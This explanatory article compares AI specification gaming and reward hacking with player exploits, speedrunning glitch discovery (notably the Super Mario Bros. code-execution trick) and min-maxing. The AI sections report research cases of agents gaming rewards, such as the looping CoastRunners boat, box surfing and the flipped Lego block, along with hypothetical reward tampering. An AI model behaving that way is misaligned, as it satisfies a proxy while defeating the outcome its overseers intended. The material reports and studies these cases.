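# Player exploits, min-maxing and speedrunning compared with specification gaming by AI

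## What is specification gaming, and what do players do that resembles it?

Specification gaming is behaviour by an artificial intelligence (AI) system that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the outcome its author intended. People who play games have long done something similar, and one of the standard AI examples comes from a video game. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, most human players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), described what happened when the company trained a system to play for those points. The boat found an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared.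 It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games on the assumption that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. Later accounts differ slightly from OpenAI's. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), the DeepMind article whose definition opens this section, describes the points as an extra reward for hitting green blocks on the way to the real goal, whereas in OpenAI's account they are the game's score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, calls CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI describes it as a web game.

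### How a score becomes an objective

OpenAI trained the boat by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent is the computer system that chooses the actions, and the environment is whatever it acts in, in this case the water, the course, the other boats and the targets. A reward function turns what happens in the environment into a number, the reward. In an example from Dharna and colleagues, a household robot might get positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training makes actions followed by more reward more likely, and after many repetitions the agent has a policy, meaning a way of choosing what to do in each situation. The researcher's intentions affect training only through the reward. In CoastRunners the reward was the score, so training strengthened whatever raised the score.

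A score used this way is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. Proxies are also used when a goal is easy to detect but reached too rarely to learn from. In the dungeon game NetHack, players win by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. Agents do this so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for it alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there over and over.

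The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy in 1975. People usually quote it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", but the original wording was narrower. According to Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Goodhart claimed that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, adds that the regularity may be real and still depend on the institutions in place when someone collected the data.

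That seems a fair description of the boat race. Hitting targets and getting round the course plausibly go together for people who are trying to win. An agent trained only on points doesn't have that aim, so it may do one without the other.

Suppose a designer wants players to win a race but instructs them to score as many points as they can. Finishing takes 100 seconds and earns 1,000 points, while circling a loop of targets earns 30 points every 2 seconds. In 100 seconds, a player who drives to the finish scores 1,000 points, and a player who circles the loop 50 times scores 1,500. The circling player has followed the written instruction better, although only the player who finished did what the designer wanted.

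The reappearing targets matter as much as the size of the prize for finishing. Raising the prize to 2,000 points would make finishing worth more than looping in a session of 100 seconds. Without a time limit, however, the loop passes 2,000 points after 134 seconds, and it will pass any other fixed prize if the player keeps going. Dharna and colleagues similarly say that the agent in the real game would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or if there had been no lagoon.

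### A formal definition

When the objective that an agent exploits is a reward signal, researchers speak of reward hacking. (Many people now also use the phrase loosely, and not without dispute, for language models that cheat on tasks.) Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term its first formal definition. Take two reward functions, the proxy and the true one, which captures what the designer really cares about. For any policy x, let P(x) be the total reward it can expect under the proxy and T(x) the total it can expect under the true function. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, a and b, such that

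P(a) < P(b) and T(a) > T(b).

Switching from a to b improves the score but worsens the result. In the invented race, a is finishing and b is circling.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room has a true value of 1. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. This proxy is hackable because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is safe because no choice of rooms scores higher than another by the proxy but has a lower true value.

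This safety disappears if the robot can act by chance. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen, and another tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads. The kitchen policy earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, while the coin policy earns one half under both, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are considered, including those that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions is constant and so ranks no policy above another.

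The result is a little less damning than it sounds, because it concerns whether a harmful switch exists anywhere and leaves open whether training would find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative. They also cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues trained agents on faulty proxies they had built by hand, and hacking occurred in five of the nine settings.

### Legal moves and faulty code

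The boat in the lagoon broke no rule of its game, but other agents have scored by exploiting faults in the software. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues that Dharna and colleagues describe, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes and ramps. The reward was sensible enough, since hiders gained by staying hidden and seekers by finding them. But the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, and seekers learned to climb onto a box and surf on it to the hiders' shelter.

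Dharna and colleagues separate the two kinds of case partly by how they are fixed. The designer usually has to change what earns reward when the agent games the score by legal moves, and to fix a bug or enforce an unstated limit when it exploits the environment. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, since rewards and environment together make up the task. In an early version of the playground, which had no outer edge, hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the area, so the case could count as either kind.

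The distinction makes no difference to the agent either. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) says that if an agent finds a software fault that yields reward, then from the agent's point of view "this is not a bug, but simply how the ...".

Some researchers also distinguish specification gaming from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes its reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a hypothetical board-game agent that tampers with the sensor counting the score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats tampering as a separate problem from gaming because a more accurate reward function might not help, and the hardware and software might need protection instead. Skalse and colleagues call this distinction "somewhat imprecise" because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other act.

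Some of what players do uses only legal moves, and some relies on faulty code. An exploit is any use of a game's rules or code to gain an advantage its designers did not intend, and a glitch is behaviour of the software that its programmers did not intend. Exploits that rely on glitches are in the same category as the seekers' box surfing. For example, an agent trained on the arcade game Q*bert stepped on certain blocks just before the level changed, which left the game stuck in its end-of-level sequence, adding points until the score reached a million. Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* notes that players have reproduced the trick in tool-assisted speedruns, in which software plays back inputs that someone composed frame by frame. The most drastic glitches permit arbitrary code execution, which lets a player make the game run instructions of their choosing.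 A tool-assisted run of Super Mario World did this in 2014 through ordinary controller inputs.

Min-maxing is similar to the boat example. It means putting every available resource into what the rules reward most and as little as possible into the rest. For example, a role-playing game might give each new character 20 points to divide between strength and charm. The designer hopes players will create varied characters, but nearly all the treasure comes from fights. A player who puts 19 points into strength and 1 into charm is following the rules exactly as written. If that character does so well that nobody has a reason to build any other, the player has found a degenerate strategy, a way of playing so much stronger than the rest that it removes the choices the designer wanted to offer.

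Speedrunning is harder to classify because the game's designer and the speedrunning community can want different things. A speedrun is an attempt to finish a game, or a defined part of it, as fast as possible. One runner may save time by skipping every optional fight, which the rules allow, and another by slipping through a wall that the programmers thought was solid. Whether the second run counts depends on its category, the goal and restrictions that the community sets for runs it wants to compare. A runner who goes through the wall in a category that permits it has defeated the designer's intention but done what the community asked.

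With that complication noted, the parts of the two activities line up as follows.

| In a game | In training | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Researcher | Has an outcome in mind |
| Written rules and code | Environment | Fix what is possible |
| Score | Reward | Stands in for the outcome |
| Player | Agent | Chooses the actions |

People also patch both games and AI systems, changing the rules, code or rewards after someone finds a fault. CoastRunners is an example from both gaming and AI. Its designers wrote the score for people who would want to win the race anyway, and OpenAI then used that score as the entire reward for an agent.

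### How the comparison arose

AI researchers were citing players' exploits before specification gaming had a settled name. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites the Super Mario World run as evidence that complicated systems are likely to contain some workable hack. The comparison reached a wider public through Krakovna's (2018) list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, published on 2 April 2018. She gathered 30 cases at first, which had been scattered over several collections, and invited readers to send more. She wanted behaviours that were "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", which excludes agents that merely play badly.

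Later that year, according to Kotaku, Jim Crawford, who made the puzzle series Frog Fractions, shared the list on Twitter, as did other developers and journalists. One entry, repeated in the blog post *How AI Agents Cheat*, describes an agent that kills itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2. Under the reprint at Kotaku Australia, two commenters compared the agents to players unprompted. One said that if glitching was good enough for speedrunners, it was good enough for machines, and the other thought an agent's preference for glitches matched how they had played games as a child. Two comments prove little, but they do show that the comparison came readily to some people who play games.

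By April 2020, when Krakovna and colleagues published their article at DeepMind, the list had grown to around 60 examples. They also discussed when an unexpected solution is a good one, a question familiar from arguments about clever play. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. That is a success if the aim is to test whether a learning algorithm can maximise a given reward, but a failure if the aim is to stack blocks. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move startled human experts and proved pivotal in the game. Krakovna and colleagues say that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

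## How do speedrunners find glitches, and can AI agents do the same?

One of the biggest recent discoveries in Mario speedrunning began on 13 March 2025, when a Twitter user called LuigiSidekick, who wasn't a speedrunner, posted a clip of Super Mario Bros.: The Lost Levels crashing in its final level, 8-4. The Lost Levels is the 1986 sequel to Super Mario Bros., sold in Japan as Super Mario Bros. 2. According to GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game*, LuigiSidekick was playing on a Nintendo Switch, which displayed an error message and returned to the menu of games. Nothing came of the clip for about two weeks.

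On 28 March a player known as Simplistic6502 came across it in a Discord server for people who write software for old Nintendo consoles. *Mario's Next ACE*, an issue of the weekly speedrunning newsletter The Gold Split, credits Simplistic6502 as the first to reproduce the crash in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. An emulator can stop the game at any frame and display the contents of its memory, so Simplistic6502 could look for the cause.

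Four days later, alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues (2025) submitted *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.818*, a tool-assisted speedrun that used the crash to jump to the ending. People couldn't do this by hand until threecreepio, LeKukie and Niftski devised a setup for it. Niftski first managed it when playing only level 8-4, and later in a full run that beat his previous world record by more than 12 seconds. The best players were already finishing the game in under eight minutes, and The Gold Split put the time saved in the final level at 17 seconds.

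### How a crash becomes an ending

The trick is a case of arbitrary code execution, which The Gold Split explains in simplified form. The game has six slots in memory for objects such as enemies, coins and fireballs. The two bytes straight after those slots hold a value that the game reads at the end of the room to decide which code to run next. (A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and two bytes are enough to give an address in the console's memory.) If the player makes a seventh object appear, the game has no slot for it and overwrites those two bytes.

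| Place in memory | In normal play | After the glitch |
|---|---|---|
| Slots 1 to 6 | Up to six objects | Six objects |
| The next two bytes | Address of the code that should run next | Address of the code that shows the credits |

If the new address is meaningless, the game crashes. A player who controls the address can choose the credits.

The account by alexyweb and colleagues is more complicated, and it is probably the better guide because they built the run. In their version the overflowing object and the final address are two separate things:

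1. Some enemies, including Bowser and the long rotating bars of fire in level 8-4, take up two slots. If no slot is free for the second half, the game goes on searching past the end of the slots and writes to the first byte that contains zero.
2. The first time this happens, the game writes to a byte it doesn't use, so nothing goes wrong. The second time, it reaches the list that records which kind of enemy is in each slot. A green Koopa Troopa has the number 0 in that list, and the game replaces it with 132, which isn't a normal enemy.
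3. When the game looks up the code for enemy 132, it gets an address among its timers, three bytes before the place where it records the buttons on the two controllers. The processor begins to treat those bytes as instructions.
4. Each controller has eight buttons, which together make one byte. Holding B and Select on the second controller makes the number 96, the processor's instruction for returning to where it came from. This keeps the game from crashing while the player gets ready.
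5. When Mario takes damage, a timer changes and the processor moves on to the controller bytes. The right buttons now make an instruction to jump to an address stored elsewhere, in two bytes that hold the horizontal positions of Mario's fireballs. With the fireballs at 129 and 170, the address is inside the routine for the axe that ends the game, and the ending begins.

The two accounts also disagree about the held buttons. The Gold Split says that holding them stops the game from clearing its slots. Some of the difference may be because it describes the setup for human players, but its writer also admits to understanding only part of the mechanism.

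In February 2026, HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues (2026) took nine more frames, about 0.15 seconds, off the tool-assisted run with *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.668*. Their run is 19.25 seconds faster than the best tool-assisted run without code execution, which the community counts as a separate category.

### The original game

The original Super Mario Bros. has the same fault in its code, but alexyweb and colleagues thought the trick wouldn't work there. No level seemed to have the right enemies in the right places, and even if one did, the cartridge version would probably freeze. In the write-up published with the eventual run, threecreepio recalls being confident that it was impossible but deciding to check anyway.

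The search concentrated on the version for the Famicom Disk System, a Japanese add-on that loaded games from disks. An instruction that freezes the cartridge version doesn't freeze this one. The disk version also has an unusual "minus world", a glitched area where the game reads some of its own program code as a list of enemies. That list includes many Bowsers and Koopas, the enemies used in the earlier glitch.

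From April to October 2025, threecreepio tried every combination of enemies that the game would produce, giving up and coming back several times. The minus world is underwater, where Mario can't stomp on enemies and enemies don't turn round when they collide. By the end of the year, the plan depended on one Goomba, a small walking enemy, going right instead of left. Then threecreepio remembered that the game replaces Goombas with Buzzy Beetles once the player has finished it. A Buzzy Beetle turns to face the player when it lands, so Mario could lead it to Bowser and fill the last slot.

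This time there was no green Koopa to overwrite. The fault instead changed the byte that records whether Mario is walking, jumping or climbing, which sent the processor to the graphics chip, where the data are hard to control. The speedrunner Kosmic said on a live stream that the trick was extremely close but not possible. Another member of the community, OnehundredthCoin, had been writing an emulator and had recently studied that part of the chip closely. He heard Kosmic's remark and asked for the details.

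OnehundredthCoin worked out that the processor would read the height of a nearby Blooper, a squid-like enemy, as an instruction. He used a program to test all 256 possible values and found about 20 that wrote to a potentially useful place. threecreepio then compared them with the game's code to see what each would do. The most promising one came close to the controller bytes but couldn't reach them. Simplistic6502 then noticed that playing as Luigi would shift some of the writes by one byte. One of the shifted writes damaged the code for power-ups, so a mushroom coming out of a block sent the processor to the controller bytes. The game's code could be overwritten only because the disk system keeps it in writable memory.

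The trick doesn't work reliably on a real console. Each time the console powers on, the clocks of its processor and graphics chip line up at random in one of four ways, and some of these alignments give the wrong value. The trick doesn't work at all on consoles with early versions of the graphics chip. The team got it to work on original hardware at least three times.

The code execution setup is also slower than playing normally. HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* gives a time of 5 minutes 15 seconds, about 30 seconds behind the world record, although the rest of its headline promises broken speedrun records. Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* also reports that the setup takes longer than finishing the game. An earlier run had already achieved code execution in Super Mario Bros. by starting a different game and swapping cartridges.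 Kotaku quotes Kosmic as saying the work was "more so about the achievement of making it possible and solving it".

### What glitch hunters do

Many people just restart a game when it crashes, and The Gold Split says its writer would have ignored this crash too. Players need some idea of what usually causes such faults to notice that one might be useful, and those who have that idea may not be the ones who run into the faults.

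Speedrunners find some glitches more deliberately. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025), a paper by AI researchers, some of them speedrunners, describes glitch hunting as exploring parts of a game that players think may be vulnerable. Hunters often try things that have caused glitches in other games, since many games share an engine or parts of their code. They did this when they took a glitch from The Lost Levels and tried it in the original game. Professional testers look mainly for faults that spoil the game for ordinary players, so they may not be interested in one that saves a speedrunner two seconds.

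After noticing a glitch, hunters have to reproduce it and, separately, explain it. Once Simplistic6502 could repeat the Lost Levels crash, anybody with the same setup could crash the game, but nobody could control where the processor jumped until they knew which bytes it was reading. In the original game, the explanation took most of the year and depended on people reading the program instruction by instruction.

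A glitch that works may still not be worth using. Speedrunners call planning a path through a game routing, and a new trick can change parts of the route far from where it is used. In BioShock, according to Cook and colleagues, players found a skip that saved time but left them without a skill they had relied on later, so they had to replan several levels. Routing was easy in The Lost Levels because the trick works only in the last level, so the route before it could stay almost the same. In the original game, the player has to get through the minus world, play on as Luigi, trigger the fault, reset the console and start again in level 3-1, which takes more time than the skip saves.

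Once a glitch is found, someone has to learn to perform it. When players first found many of the tricks now used in Super Mario Bros., they thought only software could perform them. People later managed some, either by getting better or by finding an easier way to trigger the same effect. Speedrunners also make tools for practice. Cook and colleagues mention a modification of Final Fantasy IX that removes its cutscenes, which takes several hours off each attempt.

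Speedrunners share their findings throughout the process. The Lost Levels crash passed from a casual player to somebody who understood the console, then to people who compose tool-assisted runs, and then to Niftski, who could perform the result. For the original game, the team published its chat logs and a long technical account. It seems unlikely that any member could have done the work alone. threecreepio knew the game's code but not the graphics chip, and OnehundredthCoin hadn't been following the search.

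### How fast can a run get?

Tool-assisted runs have a second use besides finding glitches, which is to show people how much time is left to save. Cook and colleagues point out that a human run can equal the best tool-assisted run but never beat it. If a person did go faster, somebody could copy the button presses into a file, and the file would become the new best tool-assisted run. Write H for the best human time, T for the best tool-assisted time and M for the shortest time the game permits. Under the same rules and on the same version of the game,

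M ≤ T ≤ H.

This is the current limit on human times, and M is usually unknown. T falls when someone finds a better trick or finds wasted frames, such as the nine found in February 2026. Proving that a run is the fastest possible would require showing that certain frames are unavoidable or checking every state the game can reach.

Records do settle into a pattern as they fall. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,731 world records from 25 speedrunning categories, taking every category of the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com that had at least 50 records. They found that each improvement tends to be smaller than the last and that the shrinkage follows a power law. If R(t) is the t-th record in a category, their model is

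log log (R(t) / R(t+1)) = α + β log t + noise.

When an improvement is small, the inner logarithm is close to the proportional improvement. Under the model, a typical improvement is therefore about e^α × t^β, with somewhat different values of α and β in each category. When the model was fitted to the first ten records in every category, α averaged −2.03 and β averaged −1.30.

At those averages, a record of one hour would typically fall by a little over seven minutes if it were the first in its category, 24 seconds if it were the tenth, and 3 seconds if it were the fiftieth. Each doubling of the number of records cuts the expected improvement by about 60 percent. When Erdil and Sevilla used the fitted model to predict later improvements, its average error was 0.59 percent of the record, compared with 0.77 percent for always predicting no change, so the pattern helps predict individual records,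 but only modestly.

The trend also has exceptions, which Erdil and Sevilla call trend breaks. In a few of the 25 categories, slow progress suddenly sped up, but no category seemed to have more than one such break. There were too few breaks to model, and every method predicted the largest improvements badly. The Lost Levels discovery looks like an improvement of this kind. Niftski's 12 seconds were about 2.5 percent of a run just under eight minutes long. The average curve would predict a gain of that size at around the third or fourth record in a category, and Lost Levels was presumably well past that point by 2025.

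Erdil and Sevilla also applied a similar model to 435 machine-learning benchmarks, with data up to November 2021, and concluded that sudden large improvements were unlikely but possible. Most benchmarks had too few successive records to distinguish a power law from an exponential decline.

### Why game-playing agents rarely meet glitches

AI researchers have been building systems that play games for decades, but those systems have found fewer glitches than one might expect. The Q*bert agent shows that AI systems can find them. Cook and colleagues give several reasons why this is uncommon, most of which concern how researchers set up the game.

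Researchers often limit what an agent may do. They usually want a realistic opponent, a model of an average player or a system that beats people at the game as intended, and they expect each of these to avoid glitches. They may therefore give the agent a list of sensible moves, which can exclude the odd inputs that trigger glitches. In Resident Evil 7, speedrunners repeatedly open the graphics menu during a run to change the maximum frame rate. Cook and colleagues know of no game-playing agent that has had access to a game's settings.

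Timing also limits AI agents. Super Mario Bros. runs at about 60 frames a second, but in a well-known Mario competition for AI systems, each agent chose an action only 25 times a second, about once every 2.4 frames. Many glitches need a button press on one exact frame. An agent on that schedule couldn't reliably perform such a glitch in the original game, let alone discover it.

The agent may not be playing the original game, either. Researchers wrote their own version of Pac-Man for the competitions of the 2010s. It didn't contain the fault that ruins the screen at a late level of the arcade game, so no agent could have found it.

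To see what happens without these restrictions, Cook and colleagues ran a small experiment with Celeste Tech Training, a game that teaches speedrunning techniques for the platform game Celeste. In Celeste, spikes kill the player only if the player is moving towards them, so a player can jump up through a row of spikes from below, touch the floor, and use it to jump and dash again. The researchers wrote a program that generated random button presses, with a new input on every fifth frame, and scored each attempt. The program rediscovered this "spike jump" after a short series of attempts.

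The experiment was an easy test because the researchers had reset the game to a level built for that trick and knew what success would look like. They acknowledge that finding a known glitch again is different from glitch hunting. To make a program look for a new way across the spikes, they would have to forbid the spike jump, which is awkward because a player can do it with many different timings and with useless inputs mixed in. They suggest rewarding only attempts faster than the known trick, or using levels that nobody knows how to finish. They also built a second program that looked for unfamiliar game states and could run on unmodified games, but they report no new glitch from it.

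### Language models as speedrunners

A larger test, *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026), gave nine games to agents built on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The games range from Super Mario Bros. and Pokémon to the strategy game Civilization. Some are free games that resemble famous ones, such as SuperTux, which plays much like Mario. The researchers included these because a model's training data probably contains far less about them. Most of the tasks are short, such as one level of a platform game, a lap of a racing game, or the part of Pokémon up to the first gym badge.

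The agents worked in three settings. In the online setting, an agent sees the screen and chooses its next action, or a short series of actions, while the game runs. In the two offline settings, it writes a complete list of inputs, frame by frame, and submits it to be played. It then learns whether the run reached the goal and in how many frames, or how far it got, and it edits the list and tries again, usually for 200 turns. The agent starts with nothing in one offline setting and with a working but slow run in the other, called the seeded setting.

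Both offline settings are similar to making a tool-assisted run, because the agent needs no reflexes and can place an input on any frame. But people set all the records used for comparison while playing in real time, so in principle an agent could match a record by submitting the same button presses.

No agent matched the world record in any of the games. In the main comparison, the best agent took on average more than twice as long as the record. The online results for Pokémon varied the most. The human record for reaching the first badge is about 40,435 frames, or about 11 minutes at roughly 60 frames a second. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames (about 44 minutes), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol took 283,474, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 took 477,140. When Fujinuma and colleagues gave Opus 5's run to a set of models as a starting point, none improved it by more than 1 percent.

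The agents did much better on SuperTux, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result depended on how many candidates it could test. Starting from a slow run of 9,498 frames, it reached only 9,428 after 200 turns. The researchers then repeated the test but let it try as many as 200 candidates of its own on each turn before submitting one. It finished with a run of 1,847 frames, about two seconds slower than the world record and within 7 percent of it.

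The difference is partly due to testing, since 200 turns with 200 candidates each allow up to 40,000 attempts instead of 200. But most of the improvement came from getting away from the slow run that the model had been given. The same model had also reached 1,918 frames with no extra testing when it started from nothing. Testing its own candidates let it get away from the slow run, but the result was only 71 frames faster than when it started from nothing. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did slightly better from nothing than with the slow run and the extra tests.

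This sensitivity to the starting point matters for glitch hunting, because a speedrunner who finds a large skip usually has to abandon a route that already works. Fujinuma and colleagues do report some success at improving good runs. GPT-5.6-sol cut three frames from a 2003 tool-assisted run of Super Mario Bros., although faster runs had long since replaced it. Combining two near-optimal runs cut 26 frames from the faster one.

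Fujinuma and colleagues don't report, in the main text or the appendices, that any agent found or used a glitch. They list discovery among the abilities their benchmark measures, and their example is the glitch that speedrunners found in Super Mario Bros. after 40 years. The closest they come to testing it is in the Mario Kart 64 results in the appendix, where the human record uses a shortcut that skips most of the track, but every model drove without shortcuts. All the Mario Kart runs that finished had started from a working run supplied by the researchers, which may have held the models back in the same way as on SuperTux.

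The absence of glitches isn't strong evidence that such agents can't find them. The Pokémon record comes from a category that forbids glitches, so they don't explain the fourfold gap there. A single early level of a platform game offers little opportunity for a trick like the one in The Lost Levels, which works only in the final level. The researchers also mainly counted frames, so they might have missed a small glitch in a fast run.

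The scoring raises a more basic difficulty, because an agent that receives only an outcome and a frame count has little reason to investigate a crash. If an agent had submitted inputs that crashed the game as LuigiSidekick did, the offline rules would presumably have counted the run as a failure to reach the goal, and the agent would have gone back to an earlier version. The speedrunners learned more from that crash than from any successful run because they stopped trying to finish the level and looked at the memory. In the stricter versions of the test, an agent would have no means of doing this.

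A fairer test of glitch hunting would give agents an emulator, a view of memory and a reward for unexplained behaviour. Cook and colleagues propose a competition in which agents look for as many glitches as they can, but they caution that a contest based on known glitches may not measure the ability to find an entirely new kind. They also think an AI system could be useful without doing the whole job. OnehundredthCoin's program was a modest example of sharing the work this way, since it tried 256 values and left people to work out what the results meant.

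## How does min-maxing lead players to strategies the designers did not want?

The Lost Levels glitch was useless until somebody could read the console's memory. Min-maxing usually takes less investigation, because players can often find the best choice by doing arithmetic on numbers the game displays.

In the invented role-playing game, each new character again gets 20 points, but this time the player divides them between strength and speed. If a is the number of points in strength and b is the number in speed, then a + b = 20. The best split depends on the formula that turns the points into damage.

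| Damage | 10 in each | 20 in strength, 0 in speed | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10 + a)(10 + b) | 400 | 300 | An even split |
| 3a + 2b | 50 | 60 | Everything in strength |
| a² + b² | 200 | 400 | Everything in either one |

The first formula multiplies the two attributes. If the player moves d points away from an even split, the damage is (20 + d)(20 − d), or 400 − d². An even split is best, but a split of 21 and 19 still gives 399. In the second formula, moving a point from speed to strength always adds 1 damage, so the player should move every point to strength. In the third, each extra point in an attribute adds more damage than the one before, so putting every point in one attribute, whichever it is, beats any mixture.

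The character's starting values matter too. If a magic sword changes the first formula to (30 + a)(10 + b), an even split gives 40 × 20 = 800, but putting all 20 points into speed gives 30 × 30 = 900. The product is still highest when the two attributes are equal, but the player now has to spend every point on speed to make them equal.

Charm, from the earlier version of the game, appears in none of these formulas. Each point put into charm leaves one fewer for strength or speed, so a player who cares only about damage leaves charm at zero.

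The Civilization series of strategy games rewarded players for building many small cities. Soren Johnson, a designer who worked on the series, explained why in Game Developer's *Water Finds a Crack* (2011). A city works one tile of land for each of its citizens and gets its home tile free. An empire of 100 citizens therefore works 105 tiles if it has five cities and 150 if it has 50, because each city adds one tile. Players called this strategy "infinite city sleaze". It made the hardest difficulty level trivially easy, but left them with as many as a hundred cities to manage. Civilization IV countered it by adding an upkeep cost that rose with the number of cities.

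### Loops that feed themselves

Players of Civilization III could also chop down a forest for 10 units of production, replant it and chop it down again for as long as they liked. This loop yielded the same amount each time, like the ring of targets in CoastRunners. A loop's output can grow much faster if the player can use that output to improve the loop.

The Elder Scrolls role-playing games have well-known examples involving potions. In Morrowind, more intelligent characters brew stronger potions, and one kind of potion raises intelligence. The player brews it, drinks it, and brews a stronger one. In Skyrim, a later game, the loop is longer. A potion that strengthens restoration magic also strengthens enchanted clothing that improves the wearer's alchemy. The player drinks the potion, takes the clothing off and puts it on again, and can then brew a stronger version of the same potion.

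A simple model shows when such a loop gets out of hand. Let x(n) be the strength of the nth potion, and suppose that

x(n+1) = 100 + k·x(n).

The 100 is the strength of a potion the player can brew without help, and k is the share of one potion's strength that carries over to the next. If k is 0.5 and the first potion has strength 100, the next three have strengths of 150, 175 and 187.5. Each potion closes half the remaining gap to 200, and the sequence settles there because 100 + 0.5 × 200 is 200 again. If k is 1.2, the first four strengths are 100, 220, 364 and 537. The tenth is about 2,600, the twentieth is about 18,700, and the strengths grow without limit.

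If k is at least 0 but below 1, the strength settles at 100/(1 − k). That limit is 1,000 when k is 0.9 and 10,000 when k is 0.99. When k is 1, the strength grows without limit. Designers can therefore let potions strengthen later potions, but a small mistake in the numbers may turn a modest bonus into an enormous one.

### Printing money in EVE Online

In 2012 five players built a loop of this kind in EVE Online, a science-fiction game in which players trade and fight in a shared galaxy. The game's main currency is ISK. Players can also join the militias of warring factions and earn Loyalty Points, which they exchange in their faction's store for items they can sell to other players.

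CCP Games' *Factional Warfare overhaul*, a post by EVE's developer before an expansion called Inferno, explains what the company wanted. Missions against computer-controlled opponents paid the most, and CCP wanted to reward people who took risks fighting other players. It therefore announced a new formula for the points a player earned by destroying an enemy's ship:

points = (ship's market value − maximum insurance + value of fittings + value of cargo) / 10,000.

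In one of CCP's examples, a freighter is worth 1,115 million ISK, has maximum insurance of 839 million and carries cargo worth a billion. It yields 127,600 points, compared with 2,000 under the old rules.

CCP had thought about abuse. It always subtracted the maximum insurance so that players couldn't profit by insuring ships and destroying them. Dividing by 10,000 also seemed to make it pointless for players to destroy their own goods. If a point was worth 1,000 ISK, a player who destroyed 10,000 ISK of cargo would get back a tenth of its value.

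Most of the detail about what followed comes from *Goons 4x4ing through the Sandbox*, a boastful post on the game's forum by one of the five (Aryth, 2012). The group belonged to Goonswarm, a large alliance of players. They studied the formula before its release and used a spreadsheet to look for weaknesses in the new system. When Inferno came out, they enlisted spare characters in opposing militias, loaded freighters with minerals and had one character destroy another's ship.

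At first, a bug made the game pay for all the cargo in an explosion, even cargo that survived, and the players could collect what survived and blow it up again. If half the cargo survives each time, one load pays 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, or twice its value. That agrees with Aryth's statement that the bug doubled the rewards.

The group also made the points worth more. Store prices fell as a faction captured and upgraded more territory, and players could donate points towards upgrades. The group donated enough to raise the Minmatar faction to its fourth tier, where store prices were half the normal ones. According to Aryth, the faction's other members thought they had reached the tier themselves.

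At those prices, a hydromagnetic datacore, a type of component, cost 25 points and 25,000 ISK. CCP valued it at 317,000 ISK, so with the bug, destroying one paid about 63.5 points. Aryth says the group could turn points into goods worth 2,000 ISK a point. A datacore therefore cost the equivalent of 75,000 ISK and returned 127,000, which makes k about 1.69 if we ignore the cost of the ship. When CCP stopped paying for surviving cargo, the return fell to about 63,500 ISK and k to 0.85. Aryth confirms that the loop then lost money.

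The group responded by changing the prices that went into the formula. CCP valued each item at a rolling average of what players had recently paid for it, so a single sale could greatly change the average for an item that few people bought. Suppose an item has sold nine times at 10,000 ISK, and a player then sells one to another of their own characters for 10 million. The average rises to about a million, although the player still has the money. Until CCP next updates its prices, another copy bought for 10,000 ISK earns about 100 points when it explodes, or one point for every 100 ISK spent.

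Aryth's group tested this on an implant, a character upgrade, that hardly anyone bought. They traded it among themselves at high prices and waited for CCP's valuation of it to rise. After doing the same with an unpopular item from the faction store, they got points for 81 ISK each, about a twenty-fifth of what a point had been worth. They bought so many implants with these points and sold them so quickly that implant prices collapsed.

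CCP Games' *The FW Exploit 2012* (2012) confirms the price manipulation and the staged killings, and reports that five players were involved over about two weeks. CCP classed the scheme as an exploit because it let players, in effect, print points. The company took back the players' gains and returned the ISK they had put in, but left their accounts in good standing because they had eventually reported the problem.

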